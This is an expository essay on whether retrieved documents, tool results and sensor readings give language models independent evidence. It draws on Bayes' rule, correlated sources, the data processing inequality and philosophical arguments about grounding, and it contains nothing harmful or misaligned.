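# Do external inputs give language models independent evidence, or more of the same signal?

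## What counts as an external input, and what makes evidence independent

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It produces answers, essays and computer code by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next fragment is and picking one. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a very large collection of text well. The weights usually stay fixed after training. Without another source of information, the model can answer only from what it learned from that text, including its mistakes, and cannot find out what has happened since.

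Developers connect most models now in use to search engines, databases, cameras and measuring instruments. Whatever these return is an *external input*, meaning anything a model receives while running that its weights do not already store. Developers hope these inputs will correct the model where it is wrong, as a thermometer reading corrects a guess about the temperature. Critics reply that the model still has to interpret the reading, and that the documents it finds often come from the same body of writing it was trained on. The disagreement rests on an old problem about evidence, which is how to tell when a second report adds something to the first and when it only repeats it.

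### From a context to the next token

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes how text is converted into numbers for a language model. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones, from a vocabulary of about 32,000 to 128,000 entries. Each token has a number that identifies a row in a large table. The row is a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, that places the token in a space where words with similar uses lie close together. Training sets every number in the table. In Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 525 million in all, which is only a small part of the model.

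Most of the computation happens in a stack of layers built around an operation called attention. For each token, a layer multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into shares that sum to one using a function called softmax, and averages the values according to those shares. The result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. This lets the model use a fact stated early in the text when it processes a later word. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the calculation runs again.

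The probabilities therefore depend on the weights and the text the model is given. If a user types only "The capital of Australia is", a good model gives "Canberra" a high probability because of how training shaped its weights. This is the model's *learned knowledge*. Researchers call it parametric knowledge, "parameters" being another word for weights. A model ordinarily has no record of which texts a fact came from, or how many. If the user first pastes in a page from an atlas, the weights stay the same, but the probabilities may change because attention can now draw on the page.

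A model's *context* is the text it has before it when it answers. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the term as the sequence of tokens that goes into one run of the model, and the context window as the hard limit on its length. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) lists the contents for a model working on a long task: the task, the conversation so far, the commands issued and the results that came back. All of this arrives as one sequence. Special markers show where a user's turn or a tool call begins, but Roitman explains that these are delimiters the model learns to parse. The model therefore has to use its weights even to distinguish what a user asserts from what a database returned.

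### How documents, tool results, images and readings get in

The simplest external input is a document. In *retrieval*, a search program finds passages that match a query and places them in the context before the model answers. Roitman's running example is a system that monitors a patient's blood glucose. In a single pass through its layers, one model attends to the latest reading, a retrieved clinical guideline and a log of meals.

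A model has to request a tool result before it receives one. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) describes this process formally as a loop. At step t, the model writes some reasoning, r_t, and a tool call, a_t. Software outside the model carries out the call, such as a web search or database query, and returns an observation, o_t. The system appends o_t to the context, and the model goes on to its next call or its final answer. Systems that work in this loop are called agents. In *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined agent runs from real use of systems including Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and found that tool results filled the largest share of the accumulated context. Much of what a working agent reads therefore comes from outside its weights, but the amount of outside text doesn't show how much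 of it is new evidence.

Sensor readings can reach a language model in two ways. A program can write them out as text, so that Roitman's glucose monitor sends the model a line giving 142 milligrams per decilitre, a rising trend and a change of plus eight. Alternatively, a separate network, called an encoder, can turn the signal into vectors that the language model processes directly. *Lapras* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as having moved from the first method towards the second. In *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), an encoder with fixed weights summarises the series, a trainable projector converts the summary into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words, and the system inserts these among the ordinary text. Images commonly enter in a similar way, and in some designs a vision encoder supplies the keys and values to which the language model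 attends. An image can therefore reach the model without being turned into words, but it still passes through an encoder whose weights came from training.

### Bayes' rule and conditional independence

To say how much an input ought to change an answer requires a standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

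posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before the evidence arrives. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of one means the evidence has no bearing on the claim. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a statistical study of the evidence about consciousness in machines and animals, measures the strength of evidence with this ratio. For a language model, the *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers before the external input arrives.

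Suppose the odds that a bridge is closed are even, 1 to 1. A reporter who is right 80% of the time says it is closed. The reporter would say so with probability 0.8 if the bridge were closed and 0.2 if it were open, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Then a second, equally reliable reporter agrees. If the second reporter checked the bridge separately, the second ratio is also 4, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the second reporter copied the first, they would have agreed whether or not the bridge was closed, so the second ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

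Both calculations follow Bayes' rule, which uses the likelihood ratio of the second report *given the first*. This equals the ratio the report would have on its own only under *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth is known, learning one report gives no further information about the other. Two honest reporters who never meet will still tend to agree because they are looking at the same bridge. With 80% accuracy they agree 68% of the time, so their agreement is not a sign of collusion. The difference is in how often they are wrong together, which is 4% of the time for independent reporters and 20% for a reporter and a copyist. Errors that two sources tend to make on the same questions and in the same direction are *correlated errors*.

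Partial copying falls between these extremes. Suppose the second reporter copies the first half the time and goes to look the other half. The probability that the second reporter will agree with a first report of "closed" is then 0.9 when the bridge is closed and 0.6 when it is open. The ratio is 1.5, so the final odds that the bridge is closed are 6 to 1, or about 86%.

The two reports alone are not enough to determine which of these figures is right. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves a general version of this. If each report is right with probability p, two agreeing reports justify a probability of p when one is a copy of the other, and p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) when they are conditionally independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases, even if p is known exactly. In at least one case, its answer is therefore off by at least half the gap between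 the two probabilities, which is about seven percentage points when p is 80%. To do better, the rule needs information about *provenance*, meaning where each report came from and who passed it on.

If the independent reporter had contradicted the first, the ratio would have been one quarter and the odds would have fallen back to even. A copyist could not have contradicted the first reporter, so the copy adds no support for the claim. More generally, an input's agreement supports a claim only if the input could have contradicted it.

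### The morning paper, and the worth of many sources

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave this point its best-known illustration in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* places the section within his main attack, in sections 244 to 271, on the idea of a language that only its speaker could understand. In the example, someone is unsure when a train leaves and checks by remembering how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein objects that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". If nothing can test the remembered page for correctness, it cannot confirm the remembered time. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

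A language model that answers from its weights and then checks the answer against the same weights is like the traveller with the remembered timetable, and several web pages that reproduce one article are like several copies of the paper. A second copy is decent evidence about what the paper printed, since it could expose a smudged figure or a misreading of the first, but it is no evidence about whether the story is true. Whether evidence is independent always depends on the particular question and on the errors that could make the answer wrong.

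*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* adds an intermediate case. If the man buys two different newspapers that based their stories on the same wire service report, he gets more evidence than from two copies of the same newspaper, but less than from two newspapers that investigated separately.

For numerical estimates there is a formula for how much less. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose k sources each estimate some quantity, with normally distributed errors of the same variance v, and suppose that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average of the k estimates then has an error variance of v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. An average of n independent estimates would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal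 gives the number of independent sources that the k dependent ones are worth:

n = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

When ρ is 0.6, three sources are equivalent to 3/2.2, or about 1.4, independent sources. Ten are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, so the seven extra sources add only about 0.2 of an independent source.

| Correlation ρ | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
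| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit is 1/ρ, which is low even when the correlation is small. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that in repeated scientific trials, a correlation of 0.1 caps the effective number of independent trials at about ten, so a thousand trials provide hardly more evidence than a hundred. Bara's derivation explains the limit. If several reports descend from one underlying source, ρ is the proportion of each report's error variance that comes from that source. Averaging the reports reduces the errors specific to each one but leaves the shared error unchanged.

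The formula is exact only under its assumptions, but it is a fairly good guide for claims that are simply true or false. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for a case in which one source issues three reports, each right 65% of the time. When all three agree, they count as much as 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at a correlation of 0.6, where the formula gives 1.88 and 1.36. Both exact values are above 1, so it would also be a mistake to treat everything from one source as a single report, unless the reports are verbatim copies. Reports that share a source but make some errors of their own are together worth more than one, though each additional report adds less.

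### Three places where dependence can enter

An external input to a language model can fail to be independent evidence because of where it came from, how the model came to look for it, or how the model reads it. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

Sources can share an origin before the model runs. Two retrieved pages may both rest on one press release. Less obviously, a page may share its origin with the training data. Suppose an article that is 80% reliable moved a model from even odds to 4 to 1 on some claim during training, and a later search returns the same article. Multiplying the odds by four again would give 16 to 1, but the evidence still warrants only 4 to 1, and the model has no record that it has already counted the article. Experiments with copied reports test how much models double count in this way. Bara notes that provenance records can establish that one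 report derives from another but cannot prove that two reports have no common cause. Separate sensors may suffer from the same environmental noise, and separate datasets may sample the same population.

A source can also be independent of the model and still reach it through a biased search, because the model writes the query. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that each step of an agent's work builds on its own earlier outputs, so errors are correlated across steps. Suppose a model leans towards a claim and searches for pages that support it. If the search would find such a page with probability 0.95 were the claim true and 0.90 were it false, finding one is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, however careful the page's author was. A model that looks up the current temperature in Oslo also chooses its query, but the query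 doesn't favour any particular reading. The query biases the evidence when it makes one answer likely in advance. A person who writes the queries without knowing what the model believes can remove this bias, but that would not help with a page derived from the training data.

Finally, a model interprets external inputs using what it learned in training, which includes the matrices that determine how much a passage contributes to the answer and the way it puts signals into words. Chen and colleagues describe a model that receives accurate temperature readings and correctly reports a rise and a peak, but misses that the rise is temporary and recommends switching on unnecessary emergency backups. To find where such errors begin, they stopped a small model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer, then did the same with reference reasoning. By the end of the sentences describing the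 signal, accuracy was 0.22 lower with the model's own descriptions than with the reference ones on one benchmark and 0.17 lower on another, and later reasoning did not close the gap.

Reading errors matter all the more because one model tends to repeat them. Bara estimated that a small model's errors on the same document had a correlation of about 0.72 between separate runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the document's own error and the error of a single reading have equal variance. If reading errors were independent, combining a very large number of readings would double the precision of a single reading. With a correlation of 0.72, it would improve precision by about 16%.

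It is hard to settle whether reading an input through learned weights makes the input itself dependent on the model. A clerk who sometimes confuses threes and eights still learns something from a thermometer, because what the clerk writes down varies with the temperature. The prior should also influence the final answer, as Bayes' rule requires. In logarithms, the rule is log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio, so the prior has a weight of exactly one. Researchers have measured this *prior weight* in models to see how far it departs from one. The prior counts twice if it also alters the reading, so that the likelihood ratio a model assigns to a document depends on whether the document agrees with the prior. Something similar happens when one model prepares evidence for another. Bara points out that a model instructed only to paraphrase a report may correct or supplement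 it from learned knowledge, so the recipient gets a mixture of the report and what the model had already learned.

The main views of external inputs differ over which of these dependences matters, and how much. Some hold that inputs let the world correct the model, because an imperfect reader can still learn from an independent source, as the clerk does. Others hold that inputs are only more of the same signal, because the model has to read every document, image and measurement through its weights. A third group looks mainly at where an input came from, and would trust a fresh measurement more than a web page that may share sources with the training data. The choice of what to look up matters on all of these views, since a model that searches only for support will get a misleading picture even from a sound and independent archive.

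## The case that external inputs are more of the same signal

The view that external inputs bring a language model nothing new grew out of an older argument about meaning. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It cannot see either island, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander reports that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language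 alone.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the octopus stood for models that had only text. They allowed that a system with other kinds of data might learn some meaning from that data. Many models now have search engines, cameras and instruments. Anyone extending the argument to these models has to show that such inputs don't help them learn meaning.

### Generation as a walk

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the fullest attempt at this argument in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They compare human judgement with a model's output at seven stages, from taking in information to reaching a verdict, and find that the two diverge at every stage. Their conclusion about external inputs rests on their account of how a model produces text.

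On this account, training gives a model the regularities in how people write about the world, but no representation of the world itself. More data and more weights improve the model's predictions, but it still predicts only the next piece of text.

They then describe writing an answer as a random walk. Tokens are points in a network, connected by arrows that carry transition probabilities learned in training. At each step the model draws the next token from P(· | c_t), its distribution over the vocabulary given the context so far, c_t. An answer is the path of one walk, and its conclusion is only the place where the path stops. The procedure doesn't separate true continuations from false ones, because both are drawn from the same distribution. Settings such as temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn, change how widely the walk ranges but add no test of truth.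 The process therefore produces false statements in its ordinary operation. True ones appear where the learned probabilities happen to match the facts, "or when external mechanisms impose additional constraints".

Attaching a search engine puts a retrieved page into the context c_t, and the walk continues from there. If the page is wrong, the model has no separate faculty for detecting the error, and any assessment it writes of the page is a continuation of the same walk. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore argue that retrieval, tools and external memory make the system "more convincing rather than more knowing". They accept that these additions may lower some error rates, and call them "partial mitigations", but fear that they also give the output more authority while leaving it unclear who is responsible for checking it.

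In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview, which places a generated answer above the search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact and cited the story as its source. The system retrieved a real page and reported what was on it, but failed to identify the page as a joke. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on errors of this kind, attributes them to probabilistic systems with no understanding of accuracy.

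In slides for a 2026 conference of GARR, the Italian research network, Quattrociocchi writes that generated answers collapse several sources into a single narrative, and that traceability falls as fluency rises. This makes it harder to tell whether the sources are independent. If two of three retrieved pages copy the third, a reader might notice the copying by seeing all three, but has no chance of noticing it when told only that the sources agree.

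Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar argument about images and sound. A person who is unsure what is on a table can walk round the table or pick the object up, whereas a model receives "pretrained embeddings", the output of a trained encoder. Their main example is less persuasive than the general point. They write that a model reading a transcript may treat the threat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, because it has no access to the speaker's tone or face. A person reading the transcript would have no access to them either. The example is a reason to give the model a recording, and does not show that a recording would fail to help.

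The random walk is a fair description of sampling, but it isn't enough to support the argument. The distribution P(· | c_t) depends on the whole context, so changing one glucose reading in the context from 142 to 61 may change every later probability. We can't determine from the formal description whether the probabilities change by the right amount; that requires experiments. A program that applied Bayes' rule without error, then wrote its conclusion by sampling one token at a time, would also be taking a random walk through a network of tokens.

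The mathematical support has a similar gap. To support their claim that false output is a structural consequence of how models work, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that hallucination, meaning confident output that is false or unsupported, is inevitable. An article on Web Directions, a site for software and design professionals, points out that the proof exempts models that receive information about the right answers by some route other than training examples. Retrieval and tool use are such routes, so the theorem doesn't apply to models that have them, though these models may still hallucinate.

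### Borrowed grounding

A second argument, which returns more directly to the octopus, concerns what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990: how symbols that a system handles by formal rules come to refer to anything. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models get round this problem by relying on people who have already solved it. Following Harnad, they call this epistemic parasitism. Someone who writes "snow is white" has usually seen snow, and others can ask that person to justify the sentence. A model that learns from the sentence picks up the pattern that this contact with snow left in the text, but has no contact with snow itself.

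They set the argument out in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. Two routes lead from a person in some state of knowledge h to a set of propositions about the world. On the human route, the person consults content that people have written and interprets it, which yields the set P_human(h). On the other route the person writes a prompt, a trained model turns the prompt into output, and the person interprets the output, which yields P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound when

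P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

An answer is free of hallucination if the person could have drawn every proposition in it from reliable content. Any other proposition is a hallucination. This definition covers an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, whether the invented policy replaced the real one or appeared beside it. It also covers a support chatbot at the payments company Klarna that correctly answers a question about Python programming, because nothing in the company's support documents backs the answer.

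The diagram also has an arrow for experience, running directly from the person to the world. The model's route has no such arrow, and Floridi and colleagues hold that external inputs do not supply one. Tool outputs "are still content" and enter the diagram where any other text does. An image file is a representation that people made with a camera, so a model that links the word "Paris" to a cluster of pixels has found a pattern between two sets of representations. They also count robots' sensor data as representations, and add that repeating ungrounded steps does not produce grounding.

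Piantadosi and Hill (2022) hold that meaning lies in the relations among internal states, which models plainly have. Floridi and colleagues reply that in people those relations depend on bodily experience and on belonging to a community that asks for reasons. Mollo and Millière (2025) suggest that some of a model's internal states may refer to things in the world, perhaps because human feedback shaped them. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such link is second-hand, since it comes through what people wrote.

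The hardest case for Floridi and colleagues is an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025). A matching scene made the corresponding word easier for a model to predict than the co-occurrence of words alone would explain. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention components in the middle layers, and disabling some of these components made the model's predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues regard this as a more elaborate way of getting around the grounding problem. They may be right, but the experiment also measured an input changing a prediction by a path that researchers could find and interrupt, which is what matters for the question of evidence.

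Floridi and colleagues' argument is much stronger on grounding than on evidence, which is a separate question. They define content as text that humans have written, then count tool outputs and sensor data as content. This is reasonable for a retrieved web page, and it raises a real worry about shared origins. It is a stretch for a temperature that a thermometer logs automatically, because people designed the thermometer and chose its units but did not choose the reading. The test of soundness can't show whether an input made an answer more accurate, because by their own account it checks a model against a human benchmark and not against the truth.

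### Expectation, correction and calibration

Past experience shapes human perception too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that expectations, cultural schemas and social knowledge affect what a person perceives. One school in cognitive science goes further and treats perception as a kind of statistical inference. On this view, the brain predicts its sensory input, treats any mismatch as an error signal and revises its beliefs (summarised in Ku, 2026, *Seminar in Cognitive Science Summary and Thoughts*). If an input could not count as evidence because a system shaped by past experience had interpreted it, people would have no evidence either.

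Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that human judgement, though "slow, imperfect, and biased", belongs to a loop in which the world, other people and institutions "continually push back". Ku gives a reason why this should matter. An organism whose picture of the world is wrong may starve or get hurt, so consequences keep its inferences in line. This argument is better than the one about learned transitions, but narrower. It no longer objects to the reader being trained, and depends instead on how often the reader is corrected and how long the corrections last.

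People and models do differ in how the world corrects their mistakes, but only partly. An agent that issues a faulty command gets an error message on the next step and can try something else, so its environment can correct it. But the correction usually stays in the context and doesn't change the weights. Once the context is gone, the model can make the same mistake again, whereas a person who has touched a hot stove seldom touches it again.

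Celi (2026), in *Understanding Is Not in the Text*, objects that much human knowledge never depended on first-hand contact. It rests on inference and on networks of language that a community has validated. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France, for example, have never checked it first-hand. Floridi and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Guy Dove, answer this kind of objection by arguing that people can reason through language about things they have never encountered, but only on a foundation of bodily experience that models lack. Celi agrees that models have no access to the world, but thinks the important difference is that nobody who generates the text is committed to its being true.

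Other critics of the fault-lines argument dispute its claims of impossibility. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict." The critics reply that when evidence is uncertain, both people and AI systems answer if their confidence is above a threshold and hold back if it is below. On this view, they differ in calibration, or how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A well-calibrated forecaster is right about 70% of the time when claiming to be 70% sure. People get their calibration from living with the consequences of mistakes and models get theirs from statistical patterns, which may make one better calibrated than the other without making them different in kind.

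The critics are right that models can withhold an answer. A model has to produce some token, but the tokens can spell "I don't know". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tested fourteen models, and all of them abstained on some questions; Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 635 times. But the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to what they were unsure of. They were told to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no substantive answer. They followed this instruction in 6.9% to 79.6% of their abstentions, with a median of 35.6%, and eleven of the models mostly reported 1 instead. Some of the other values look like confidence in the decision to abstain.

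*PROOF* (2026) complicates the appeal to calibration by showing that a well-calibrated model can still answer when it should abstain. It gave models multiple-choice questions of fact with "I don't know" among the options, including trap questions on which every other option was false. Ministral 3 14B, a fairly small open model, was the best calibrated, with 52.4% accuracy and an average confidence of 54.7%, yet it chose a false option on 95.7% of the traps. Qwen2.5 7B, an older and smaller model, chose "I don't know" on 97.8% of the traps, but it did much the same on the ordinary questions, where it got 6.6% right at an average confidence of 97.9%. Both models are weak by current standards, and neither distinguished the questions it could answer from those it could not.

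Defenders of the fault lines can therefore reply with a principle from *The Polite Liar* (2025), that calibration scores grade probabilities, which the user may never see, and leave out what the model asserts. A model could be 60% sure of a date, be right 60% of the time in such cases, and still state the date flatly every time. However, this defence concerns how models speak and doesn't support the further claim that they have no internal signal of uncertainty at all. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test that includes unanswerable questions about videos, found that vision-language models encode restraint but fail to express it.

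### A strong claim and a weak one

"More of the same signal" can mean two things, and the evidence bears on them differently. The strong claim is that no external input can be independent evidence for a model, because the same weights process every input. The weak claim is that inputs do carry outside information, but the model discounts it or distorts it to fit its priors.

Taken literally, the strong claim implies that a model should answer any question with the same accuracy, and make the same errors, with or without an external input. Suppose someone tosses a coin after a model's training has ended, puts an accurate report of the result in the context, and asks the model how the coin fell. If the report cannot serve as evidence, the model should do no better than chance. Reliable success on even one such question would refute this form of the claim, and according to the information-theoretic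 reply, the claim also fails in principle.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not commit to that prediction, since they grant that retrieval can reduce errors. They claim that a model that cannot evaluate has no evidence in the proper sense, however often it is right, and that the condition they describe persists in accurate systems. No result about accuracy could count against this claim. It may be correct as an account of judgement, but it does not help a hospital decide whether to connect the glucose monitor.

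They do propose tests that bear on it more closely, such as whether a system asks for missing information, and whether its conclusions change when the causes change or only when the surface associations do. Quattrociocchi's experiments have a similar aim. In one, described in Scientific American, 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and had to justify each rating, so that their reasons could be compared as well as their scores. If models can pass such tests, they do not inherently lack the capacity being tested.

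The weak claim needs more care, because a model that follows Bayes' rule will also resist a document that contradicts a well-founded belief, so resistance alone does not prove the claim. Suppose a model gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a statement and then reads an independent document that is right 80% of the time. The document has a likelihood ratio of 4 if it supports the statement and one quarter if it contradicts it. The final odds depend on how the model combines its initial odds with this ratio.

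| How the model combines prior and document | Document supports the claim | Document contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 16 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Document has no effect (strong claim) | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Every document counts at half weight | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Only contradicting documents count at half weight | 16 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Prior weight of 1.5 | 32 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Prior ignored | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

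Half weight here means half the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 4 acts like a ratio of 2. The third, fourth and fifth rows are all versions of the weak claim, and they give identical odds when the document contradicts the model. Researchers therefore need to test supporting documents as well as contradicting ones to distinguish between a model that undervalues all evidence, one that undervalues only evidence against its opinion, and one that gives its own opinion too much weight.

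In the last row, the model's answer follows the text it is given. The microscopic bees example looks more like this than like a model sticking to what it learned in training, since little in that training would have made bee-powered computers seem likely. Many such cases would be evidence against the weak claim, but not against the complaint that models cannot evaluate their sources.

If the weak claim is right, a model shown an image or video will tend to report what is usually there instead of what is there. Researchers can test this by altering a familiar picture. *TRAPSBench* offers a hint. When its six models gave confident answers to unanswerable questions about a video, between 87% and 99% of those answers relied on visual details that the video did not contain. These percentages come from about 100 such failures per model, and they do not measure how often the models failed or show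 where the invented details came from. To support the weak claim, those details would have to match what the same model expected before it saw the video.

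## The case that external inputs are independent evidence, always or for some sources

The reply to the strong claim is first that external inputs can record events that happened after training fixed the model's weights. A thermometer read at noon today responds to the air at that moment, which the weights cannot have recorded. The model may estimate the temperature well from training data about Oslo in December, but its errors and the thermometer's have different causes. Sun on the casing can distort the reading, while the model's estimate can be wrong because of what people happened to write. The same goes for a careful report of yesterday's vote or this morning's coin toss.

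Defenders of the strong claim answer that the reading can't affect anything until the weights process it. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing a reading can't increase the information it carries about what was measured.

### What processing can do to a report

The *mutual information* between two quantities, written I(X;Y), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin, and it is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent. Let X be some state of the world, R a report about it and A the answer a reader gives after seeing the report. If the reader's only contact with X is the report, then A has nothing further to offer about X to anyone who already has R. The *data processing inequality* follows:

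I(X;A) ≤ I(X;R)

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what R and A together reveal about X, and they must give the same total:

I(X;R) + I(X;A|R) = I(X;A) + I(X;R|A)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The second term on the left is zero by assumption, and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;A) is at most I(X;R). Processing can therefore lose information about the world but cannot add any. The amount lost is I(X;R|A), which is what someone who had seen only the answer could still learn from the report.

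A language model's weights W also contain information about X from training, so its answer A can be informative even without the report R. If we hold W fixed, the inequality becomes I(X;A|W) ≤ I(X;R|W), where the right-hand side is the information about X that the report adds to what the weights already contain. For an accurate report of a fair coin toss that happened after training, this is one full bit.

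A page that was in the training data may provide almost no independent evidence, so the argument doesn't show that *every* input is independent evidence. The page can still be useful, because the weights are a processed version of the training text and usually hold less information than the text did. Putting the page back into the context can restore a date or figure that the model learned imprecisely, but it can't expose a mistake in the page.

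Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, illustrate the limit with a Rubik's Cube. An agent that sees one face cannot work out the stickers on a hidden face, however long it reasons, so it has to turn the cube. Liu and colleagues distinguish acquiring new evidence in this way from rearranging evidence the agent already has, such as by sorting a table. Sorting adds no information about the world, but it may help a reader who would get lost in the unsorted table. A third kind of action, probing, creates evidence that did not exist before. In one simulated laboratory, an agent builds a circuit with an unknown material to find out whether it conducts electricity. Acquiring and probing can raise the ceiling that the inequality sets, while rearranging can only bring the reader closer to it.

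A version of the inequality for probability distributions also gives a lower bound on a model's error rate. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, considers a body of text in which some share of the statements is invalid, and a model whose output stays statistically close to that text. If the share is 10% and the gap between the two distributions is at most 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), then at least 3.1% of the model's output is invalid. But Gutiérrez states that this bound need not apply to a whole system, because retrieved evidence, formal checks and rejected drafts all change what reaches the user.

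### A sensor and an unreliable reader

The inequality limits how much information can survive but doesn't guarantee that any will, so whether any does depends on the reader. Suppose a sensor in a cold store reports either "too warm" or "fine" and is right 90% of the time in both conditions. Before the reading, there is a 50% chance that the store is too warm. Someone reads the display and passes on the result to a person who knows the reader's habits.

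| Reader | Odds of "too warm" after hearing "too warm" | Odds of "too warm" after hearing "fine" | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the display | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 0.53 bits |
| Misreports it 20% of the time | 2.8 to 1 | 1 to 2.8 | 0.17 bits |
| Turns half of the "too warm" readings into "fine" | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1.7 | 0.17 bits |
| Always gives the opposite | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 | 0.53 bits |
| Ignores the display and tosses a coin | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
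| Always reports "fine" | never happens | 1 to 1 | 0 |

In the second row, if the store is too warm, the listener hears "too warm" with probability 0.74, because the sensor and the reader can both be right (0.9 × 0.8) or both be wrong (0.1 × 0.2). If the store is fine, the same calculation gives 0.26, and 0.74 divided by 0.26 is about 2.8. The reader loses two-thirds of the information, but the remaining third is about the cold store and did not come from the reader.

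The reader in the third row expects the store to be fine and tends to see what it expects, as the weak claim predicts. This loses about as much information as the random misreadings do, but unevenly. When this reader reports "too warm", the warning is as good evidence as the sensor's own, while a report that the store is fine is very weak evidence.

Only the last two readers pass on no information, because their reports don't depend on the display. With richer inputs, a model can also pass on nothing by responding to something irrelevant. If it trusted a page because of its layout, its answers would change from page to page without carrying any information about the claim. Otherwise, fixed weights can make a report less precise or bias it, but the report still carries information from the input. Floridi and colleagues are right about the weights when they write that what a model "knows" comes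 only from its training data, but the prompt in their diagram can contain a reading taken this morning.

Real evidence doesn't guarantee better decisions, because a model can pass it on and still leave its users overconfident. For example, a listener who assumes the second reader is perfect will be 90% sure that the store is too warm when they should be 74% sure.

### Thinking without senses

Mutual information is a statistical relation, so it does not answer the grounding objection, which holds that a model cannot have a thought about the temperature for the reading to support. Chalmers (2024) replies to this objection in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He states it as two premises, that language models lack senses and that genuine thought requires them. He thinks the first premise may be false and the second is more clearly false.

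Chalmers argues against the second premise by imagining a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental imagery. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a similar case, a man created floating in the air who sees nothing and cannot feel his own limbs, but would still affirm that he exists. A pure thinker might begin with arithmetic and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what is conceivable in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason against it. He considers five candidate reasons, including the theories that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience and that all thinking involves the body. He gives much the same answer to each, that the theory is plausible for some thoughts but not for all of them.

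A model with external inputs resembles what Chalmers calls a pure thinker/talker, a being that also receives and produces language. If someone tells such a being "I am conscious", it can know at least that these words have arrived. As more messages come in, it can notice patterns and form theories about the world that would explain them. It can learn history and science from testimony, as most people do. It can even think about Barack Obama, because its use of the name goes back through other speakers to him.

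Chalmers concedes that this being would never fully grasp what "red" means, and it could not think "that one" about an object in front of it. These limits matter little for using reports as evidence. Someone who has never seen a bridge can understand a report that the bridge is closed well enough to choose another route.

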